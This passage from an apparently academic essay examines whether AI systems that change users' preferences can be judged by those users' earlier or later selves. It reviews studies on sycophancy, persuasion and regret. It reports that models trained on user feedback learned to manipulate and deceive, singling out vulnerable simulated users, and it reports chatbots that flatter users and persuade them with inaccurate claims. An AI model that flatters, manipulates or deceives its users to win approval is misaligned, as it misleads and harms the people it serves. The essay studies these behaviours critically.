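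The survey gives some support to critics of the second premise, which is that the selves' reward functions can't rate a change from one self to another. Some people clearly have views about influence, and a designer could collect them. But these views concern AI in general, and someone who rejects a chatbot that pushes political opinions might welcome one that encourages exercise. Also, nobody asked the respondents again after an AI had changed them.

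Respondents also attached conditions to their wishes, for example that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". This is weak evidence against the fifth premise, that one rule has to work in all settings, because many people apparently don't want such a rule.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations, in which people chose between answers from language models. Twelve of the responses they examined made factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Truthfulness was the most popular request in the survey, at 49%, so people's choices in the moment may not meet the standard many of them set in advance, though two cases are far too few to show how often this happens.

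### Higher ratings for flattering advice

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, provide better evidence about whether people approve of AI's influence at the time. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 American participants.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a version that treated their behaviour as justified, and the others got one that treated it as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour. Yet they rated the responses 9% higher in quality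 and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions.

In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged that the person in their position was wrong. They read a single reply, then wrote a letter to the other party. Across these letters, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

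One of these experiments also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but flattery affected their judgment just as much. Disclosing that a reply comes from an AI therefore may not protect people, which matters to designers who hope disclosure will make influence legitimate.

A system that learned from these ratings would learn to flatter. That is a problem for real-time reward only if flattery is bad for people, which the ratings can't establish. Cheng and colleagues rely on two outside standards, Reddit's verdicts and the value of repairing relationships. Someone who accepts the first premise, that no usable outside standard exists, could say that the flattered participants simply got what they wanted.

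The experiments also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found in pilot work that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments compared flattery only with criticism, so one can't tell how much of the one-point gap came from the flattering chatbot raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from the critical one lowering it.

Participants gave their ratings straight after the exchange, so they had little time to regret anything. At the end of the live experiment, the researchers told everyone that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance and that it wasn't a real judgment, according to an earlier version of the article with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). That would have been a good time to ask for the ratings again, because people's approval of the flattery would count for more if they still approved after learning about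 it.

### Regret in real conversations

The best evidence on regret comes from actual use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used language models to classify the conversations. In a validation test, more than 95% of the main model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

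The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to adopt false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers also used models to look for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%.

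Many of the people who had acted against their values had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and they often regretted it at once. They typically said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But people who had adopted false beliefs, such as that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, mostly kept believing them. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result.

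Sharma and colleagues found the same split in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a much lower share.

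A plausible explanation is that people can regret an influence only if they still hold the standard by which it looks bad. The man who sent the wrong message still knew how he wanted to speak to his girlfriend, but the man who thought the police were following him judged the conversation by his new belief, which made Claude seem a great help. If this is right, approval is least informative when the AI has changed someone most. A designer who weighs the selves by their reported satisfaction, as some critics of the fourth premise would, would then favor the influences that change people most.

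However, the contrast comes partly from the method. The models used expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, so it isn't surprising that these people were unhappy. Users who sent a message that didn't sound like them and never noticed would not be counted.

The researchers could also examine only one conversation at a time, so someone who changed their mind a month later would appear in the data as satisfied. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. The figures show that some people come to regret what an AI did to them and that others approve of changes that seem to have harmed them, but they can't show how common regret is.

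### Training a system on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to use manipulation and deception to get it. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the rest.

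The behaviour that Williams and colleagues observed would count as manipulation under almost any definition. This answers a possible concern about the third premise, that all influence counts alike. The concern is that the incentives Carroll and colleagues describe are alarming only because their definition of influence includes harmless side effects. But simulated users don't have later selves, so the experiment can't show what real people would think of such treatment afterwards.

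Events since then partly support the warning. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check.

Sharma and colleagues later tested a preference model, a system that scores possible answers during training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited bad answers, for example by ending with a user asking what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such answers and sampled 32 answers to each. Picking the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't much change how common harmful ones were, so the developer's own training signal neither reflected users' apparent preference for such answers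 nor corrected for it.

### How long the changes last

Unlike the studies of flattery and regret, studies of political persuasion ask the same people for their opinions before and after talking to an AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

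Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's agreement by about 8 points relative to the control group, while the AI systems moved it by about 13. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

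Fifteen minutes with an AI can therefore leave people disagreeing with their earlier view of a policy, at least for a while. But participants said whether they agreed with the policy, not whether they were glad that an AI had persuaded them. Someone who moved from 30 to 60 might be grateful for the new facts, or annoyed to learn that the AI would have argued for whichever side the researchers assigned.

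The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. At first sight, supplying information seems like a form of influence most people would accept.

In an earlier series of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a designer who rejects the third premise can't assume that an AI is teaching people just because it gives them a lot of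 information.

These researchers contacted participants again a month after the first experiment. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so on average people had moved more than halfway back to where they would have been without the conversation.

Other changes last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. This is roughly the reverse of Bob's case, and most people would welcome the change.

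How long a change of opinion lasts doesn't show whether people endorse it. People may drop an opinion because they reconsidered and rejected it, or because they forgot the arguments. They may keep it because the arguments were good, or because they never learned that the arguments were false. The people who still agreed with GPT-4o after a month may have done so because of its inaccurate claims, so their agreement doesn't show that the way it persuaded them was sound.

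### Asking people after a break

Another way to check whether people approve of an influence is to take them away from it and ask again. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook rather than a chatbot in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They paid a random group of American users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Before and after the experiment, the users stated how much money they would need to stay off Facebook.

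The break from Facebook made people slightly happier, and they used the site less once they were free to return. The break also lowered the amount they wanted to be paid to stay away longer. Their original valuations had therefore depended partly on their daily use of Facebook.

The fourth premise is that nobody has a trusted way to compare one self's scores with another's. Here both selves stated their valuation in dollars, which gives the designer a common unit, but the designer still doesn't know which valuation to use. Perhaps the break freed people from a habit and let them see Facebook more clearly. Or perhaps they had just got used to life without it, and would have valued it as highly as before after another month online. The valuation after the break isn't neutral either, because the break is itself an influence.

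A later experiment found more direct evidence that people want to restrain their future selves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let smartphone users set limits on their own future screen time. Those given this option used social media substantially less, and the researchers estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. These users resemble tired Diana when she wishes she were someone who exercises, except that they acted on the wish. They may not have objected to how the apps had formed their habits, since someone can want to watch fewer videos without blaming whoever recommended them.

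### A more informative study

The table shows what the studies that questioned or observed real users measured, and when.

| Study | Before the change | Just after it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | Wishes about AI in general | — | — |
| Cheng and colleagues | — | View of the conflict and rating of the AI | — |
| Sharma and colleagues | — | Rating of the conversation | Only remarks in the same conversation |
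| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinion on the issue | Opinion on the issue | Opinion on the issue after a month |
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | Price for giving up Facebook | — | Price after four weeks away |

None of them asks the same person, before and after a particular change, whether they approve of the AI causing it. A study that did so could use a fairly harmless habit, such as exercising in the morning or reading the news every day, and people who agree in advance that an AI may try to change it. It could work as follows:

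1. Before the study starts, participants say whether they would like to acquire the habit and which methods the AI may use. Since asking people about their preferences can change them, as Kanwal and Tran stress, the researchers put these questions to only a random half.
2. The researchers randomly assign people to an AI that gives accurate reasons, an AI that uses flattery and one-sided claims, or no AI. The last group shows how people change on their own, which is the baseline that Carroll and colleagues use.
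3. Just afterwards, and again six months later, participants say whether they want to keep the habit and, separately, whether they are glad that the AI encouraged it.
4. The researchers then reveal exactly what the AI did, show participants their own answers from the first step, and ask once more.

The first and third steps would show how often people's earlier and later selves disagree. If they rarely disagreed, ordinary cases would look more like Taylor's than Bob's, and a rule such as ParetoUD could permit a good deal of help. The fourth step tests whether people still approve after learning what caused their approval. If they withdrew their approval of the flattering AI but not of the accurate one, that would support the view that only some kinds of influence are objectionable.

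The hardest problem is that the AI may have produced both the habit and the participants' approval of it. Comparing participants with people who had no AI helps only a little. If the participants approve of the habit more, the AI may have distorted their judgment, or they may have learned something by exercising that the others don't know.

The researchers could address this by having everyone live both ways for a few months before giving a final verdict, with half acquiring the habit first and half acquiring it last. If both halves gave much the same verdict, it wouldn't depend on the order, and a designer would have good reason to trust it. If people mostly approved of whichever life they were living when asked, their approval would be no better a guide than influenced Bob's.

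## Whether a choice that moves elsewhere is still the same problem

With better evidence, a designer could learn how often people's earlier and later selves disagree about what an AI did to them. The designer would still have to decide what the AI should do when those selves disagree. So far, every way of avoiding that decision has left the designer with another one. Critics who say the dilemma has only moved and defenders who say the new decision is easier could both be right.

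### Why something always has to be added

The critic's argument doesn't depend on the details of any proposal:

1. A rule responds only to the description it receives, so it gives the same answer to any two cases with the same description.
2. If Bob and Diana need different answers, someone has to add whatever separates them. This could be a standard of welfare, a weight for each self, a score for becoming someone else, or a list of forbidden methods.
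3. Someone also has to decide how the addition counts. It is a fact that the videos are false. It is a judgment about what matters that false videos shouldn't change Bob's mind, however much he comes to enjoy them.
4. That judgment needs a reason, and so does letting a particular person make it. Any such reason includes a further judgment about what matters.

Adding facts to the description answers Claim 1 but not steps 3 and 4. The argument therefore proves that every rule for Bob and Diana involves a value judgment. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) reports a similar view from Seth Baum, who holds that any method of combining people's preferences is a moral choice by the designer.

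To prove that every rule is unacceptable, the critic needs another premise, that a rule is acceptable only if it rests on no judgment that anyone could question. Ordinary rules fail this test too. A low speed limit outside a school rests on a judgment about drivers' time and children's safety. Anyone can question the council's right to make that judgment, but few people conclude that all speed limits are unacceptable.

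The argument also doesn't depend on people changing. If Bob's preferences stayed the same all his life, a designer who served those preferences would still be judging that they matter more than his health or his neighbours' wishes. Carroll and colleagues accept something close to this when they compare their problem to systems with several fixed goals, where combining the goals into one number also takes a value judgment. If needing such a judgment were enough to refute an objective, it would also refute the objectives for people who never change.

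### How the new choice can differ from the old one

Even if a choice remains, it matters who makes it, how often, how widely people agree on it, and whether anyone can reverse it. The table compares two ways to run Diana's trainer.

| | The designer picks one self for everyone | Each person sets terms in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | The person who gets the nudges |
| How often | Once for all users | Once for each person, or whenever the terms expire |
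| What people have to agree on | Whether tired or energised people know best | That people may make decisions about their own exercise |
| How to correct a mistake | Change the system for everyone | Change one person's terms |

Suppose a thousand people use the trainer, and 600 of them would want nudges if they thought about it carefully. A designer who sides with the energised self acts against the other 400, and one who sides with the tired self acts against the 600. If people choose for themselves and one in ten chooses wrongly, the trainer acts against only 100. With this split, letting people choose does better as long as fewer than 40% of them get it wrong. (Counting mistakes like this relies on a standard too, namely what people would want on reflection.)

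The designer still has to decide which options to offer, what to do for people who never choose, and whether a later self can change the terms. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) suggests that developers should settle in advance the questions that would otherwise stop the system from operating successfully, and leave the rest to the people it affects. The trainer needs a default to run, so its developers would choose one, but they could leave users to judge whether people know what is good for them when they are tired.

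### Terms that the later self rejects

This reply is hardest to defend when a person sets terms and later wants to break them. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. He tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Alice's instruction to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food has the same form.

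The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who can't keep to their own rules and ask others to enforce them. Carroll and colleagues think an AI could do the enforcing, and that unlike a person it can credibly commit to a plan, provided the user can't switch it off. They also point out that in the cases this research considers, it is clear what the person ought to do. Ulysses is such a case, because he clearly should avoid drowning. His success therefore doesn't show that earlier selves have authority in cases like Derek's, where the right course is in dispute.

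*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) distinguishes between people who know they are prone to temptation, who gain by binding themselves, and people who face uncertainty, who gain by staying free to respond to new information. By this distinction, the assistant has a good reason to hold Alice to her terms if she simply craves a burger, but it should let her change them if her doctor has told her that the diet is making her ill.

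The distinction works less well for Bob. Suppose natural Bob tells his recommender system never to show him conspiracy videos, sees some elsewhere, and then asks the system for more. He will say he has learned something, and the system can't reject this claim without judging whether the videos informed or misled him.

The designer also has to choose how strictly to enforce the terms. *SwitchTube* (2026) discusses software that holds people to limits they have set on their use of an app. The limit may not work if they can override it too easily, but if it is too strict, they may get frustrated and abandon the software.

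A waiting period is a possible compromise. The AI stops influencing the person for a while and changes the terms only if they still ask for the change afterwards. This suits Alice, whose craving will pass. It also protects Bob, who returns to his natural self one step after the influence stops and then withdraws the request. But energised Diana could never arrange more nudges for herself, because she would be tired again by the time she had to confirm. Derek would be even worse off, because when he asks the AI as an unhappy poet to stop encouraging him, the pause brings back his ambitious self, who asks it to start again.

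A waiting period therefore gives the decision to whichever self returns when the AI is absent, much as natural-shifts reward does. Expiry dates have a similar weakness. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodically relearning someone's preferences may not undo lock-in, because the person may ask to stay as they are. The eighteen-year-old who wants never to lose her faith would probably renew her terms every year if her assistant had kept all doubts away from her.

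The designer could enforce terms about what people eat but refuse to enforce terms that restrict what they may learn. Courts make a similar distinction when they enforce a loan agreement but not a contract to become someone's slave. Deciding which commitments can bind a later self is a value judgment, but it is much narrower than deciding which self is right, and it matters only when someone tries to back out.

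### Whether one rule has to work everywhere

The case against the eight objectives assumes that one rule has to work in all settings (the fifth premise) and that it should pick out the best policy in each. Carroll and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" that AI assistants can make acceptable trade-offs without such a rule, as people usually do when they help one another.

People's success is good evidence that acceptable help doesn't require a theory, but weaker evidence that an AI can provide such help. A teacher influences a few dozen pupils, can see when one is upset, and makes different mistakes from other teachers. A widely used AI system may repeat the same mistake with millions of people.

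One alternative is to write a different objective for each kind of system. A designer might use real-time reward where it gives good results, as in Derek's case, and ParetoUD for a recommender system like Bob's. Dobbe and colleagues likewise hold that a specification that makes sense in one context may not in another.

Strictly speaking, a collection of such objectives is still one objective. "Use the first rule in a news feed and the second in a fitness app" is a single rule if the state records which product the person is using. Rejecting the fifth premise therefore means dropping the requirement that the rule ignore the setting.

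This is difficult with a general-purpose assistant. In one evening, Derek might ask the same assistant to correct a sonnet, compare two pensions and cheer him up. Carroll and colleagues object to hand-written objectives for social media, and their objection is at least as strong here. The assistant would also have to work out which objective applied to each request.

The designer can partly answer this objection by using fewer and simpler rules. An assistant could follow a few prohibitions everywhere, ask people what they want when the stakes are high, and otherwise not try to change them. These rules wouldn't produce the best policy for Derek, but they might keep the assistant from doing anything terrible to him.

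### Acceptable policies and options on a par

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) studies this more modest kind of decision. Under what it calls collective consent, a society rules out the options it finds indefensible without choosing a winner from the rest.

A simple version for changing selves relaxes ParetoUD. (The formula is not from any of these papers.) A policy π is acceptable if, for every reachable self θ,

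EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(no action) − d

where d is the largest loss that any self may have to bear. ParetoUD's test is the case where d is zero. Each nudge costs tired Diana 110 points, so with d = 330 the trainer may nudge her three times in ten days.

This limit has two problems. First, Natural Bob loses the same 110 points for each conspiracy video, so the limit also allows three of those. Second, if the AI still maximises something within the limit, it will tend to go right up to it. Under real-time reward, it would show Bob the three videos on the last three days, for a total of 70 − 100 + 100 + 100 = 170, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. A limit protects people best if the AI isn't searching for the highest-reward policy within it.

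Another way to give up optimality is to accept that some options have no ranking. The philosopher Ruth Chang says that two options are on a par if they can be compared but neither is better and they aren't equal. One sign of parity is that slightly improving one option doesn't make it better than the other. If a life of poetry and a contented life without it were exactly equal for Derek, making the poet slightly less miserable would make poetry the better choice. But most people who are torn between the two lives would still be torn after that change.

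If Derek's options are on a par, neither initial reward, which favours poetry, nor real-time reward, which favours leaving him alone, is mistaken, so his case is no longer a counterexample to either objective. The AI still has to do one or the other, and Chang's view gives a reason to care who decides. An earlier version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that she thinks people whose reasons are on a par can create a new reason by committing themselves to one option. Derek can commit himself to poetry in this way, but a designer who has never met him can't do it for him.

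If rankings are incomplete, a series of choices can leave a person worse off even when no single choice does. Suppose that poetry is on a par with a quiet office job, and that the job is on a par with a slightly worse version of the poet's life. An AI could move Derek from poetry to the job and then to the worse version without choosing an option that ranks below the previous one. To prevent this, the AI has to compare each step with the lives he has already given up.

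### Fair ways to decide

If no theory ranks the options, people can try to agree on a way of choosing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find principles for AI that people widely regard as fair, which doesn't require finding the true moral theory. Even someone who had found that theory couldn't rely on evidence and argument to persuade everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who don't accept it. Gabriel considers three procedures for finding fair principles.

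The first looks for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are his main example. He notes that people widely accept rights not to be harmed, but that these rights give little guidance about what to aim for. Rights to particular goods give more guidance but have less support. Such a consensus could protect Bob from deception, but it is unlikely to settle whether an AI should encourage Derek.

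The second is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might want opportunities for human control. He also thinks they would choose different principles for different kinds of AI, which counts against the fifth premise.

He applies the veil to separate people, but it could also apply to Bob's selves. If each had an even chance of being either Bob and wanted the highest average score, they would choose constant influence, which averages 0 a step, over inaction, which averages −45. If they cared only about whoever was worse off, they would choose a mixture in which the AI influences Bob in 11 of 31 steps, and both selves would score the run at −900. Neither self wants this mixture, and someone has to decide how the parties treat risk, because the result depends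 on it. Carroll and colleagues briefly looked at several such rules from welfare economics and suspected that they would do no better than the eight objectives.

Gabriel's third procedure is to combine people's views, either by adding them up or by voting and debate. He prefers voting and debate because they can give the result legitimacy. But people also have to decide who votes and how, and he admits that this raises "the prospect of regress". He replies that no voting system is perfect, but people can still use public debate to find out which proposals hold up best.

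This seems right, since a procedure only has to be good enough for the people it binds. But Gabriel also wants principles to be stable, meaning that people continue to support them after seeing them in practice. An AI that influences its users could produce that support itself. If everyone in a country had been influenced as Bob was, they would vote to keep the recommender system. Benthall and Shekman suggest assessing people's interests separately from combining them, and they see this as a reason not to assess those interests while a system is learning from its users. For the same reason, people should set the rules on influence before the system has had much time to influence them, and they should hear from people who don't use it.

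Using an AI to run the debate could make matters worse. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may settle on safe abstractions instead of deciding whose interests have to give way. "Respect the user's autonomy" is such an abstraction, because both of Alice's requests were autonomous.

Dobbe and colleagues rely less on prior agreement and more on objections. They want people to be able to stop using a system without penalty (exit) and to get it changed (voice). If people keep objecting and can't reach a consensus, developers should keep open the option of not building the system. Neither protection is complete when the system changes what people want. Once influenced, Bob doesn't want to leave, and an exit that Alice can use at any moment defeats the purpose of her commitment.

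### Relaxing two premises together

Each relaxation does better with help from another. Suppose a designer rejects the third premise, that all influence counts alike, and also gives up the search for one best policy. The AI must then follow two rules:

1. It never influences anyone by misleading them or hiding what it is doing.
2. It may influence people in other ways if they agreed to this beforehand, as long as no self loses more than the limit d that they set. If they set no limit, d is zero.

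Neither rule is enough alone. If only the first rule applied, with real-time reward, the trainer would nudge Diana on all ten days, whether or not she had agreed. If only the second rule applied, with a limit of 330, Bob could get three conspiracy videos. The table shows what happens when both rules apply.

| Case | What the two rules settle | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | The AI shows him no misleading videos, however much influenced Bob would like them | When a set of true but one-sided videos becomes misleading |
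| Diana | With a limit of 330, the AI may nudge her up to three times in ten days; without one, it leaves her alone | Whether she can cancel while she is on the couch |
| Derek | The AI may encourage him only openly, and only within his limit | How much misery he may accept for the poet he will become, and which Derek can call it off |

The question remaining in Bob's case resembles the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Dobbe and colleagues describe three responses to this kind of vagueness. Some people think a sharp boundary exists and more data might reveal it, some think the world contains no such boundary, and others think it lies wherever a community agrees to put it. In Bob's case, a regulator could draw a rough line and move it later, and much deception would fall clearly on one side. Diana's remaining question is even smaller. The trainer can ask her in advance whether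 she wants a cancel button, and if her answer turns out to be wrong, she gets a few unwanted reminders.

Derek's case still raises the original problem. Suppose the unhappy poet scores each step of writing at −10 and each step without it at 0. A limit of 50 then allows Derek five steps as a poet, which is a sensible trial. But his ambitious self sets the limit and could also set it at 5,000. If the designer caps the limit, the designer decides how far ambition may outweigh misery. If the designer lets the unhappy poet end the trial, the ambitious self returns and asks for another. The AI could refuse to encourage Derek, but then he would write nothing and still long to be a poet.
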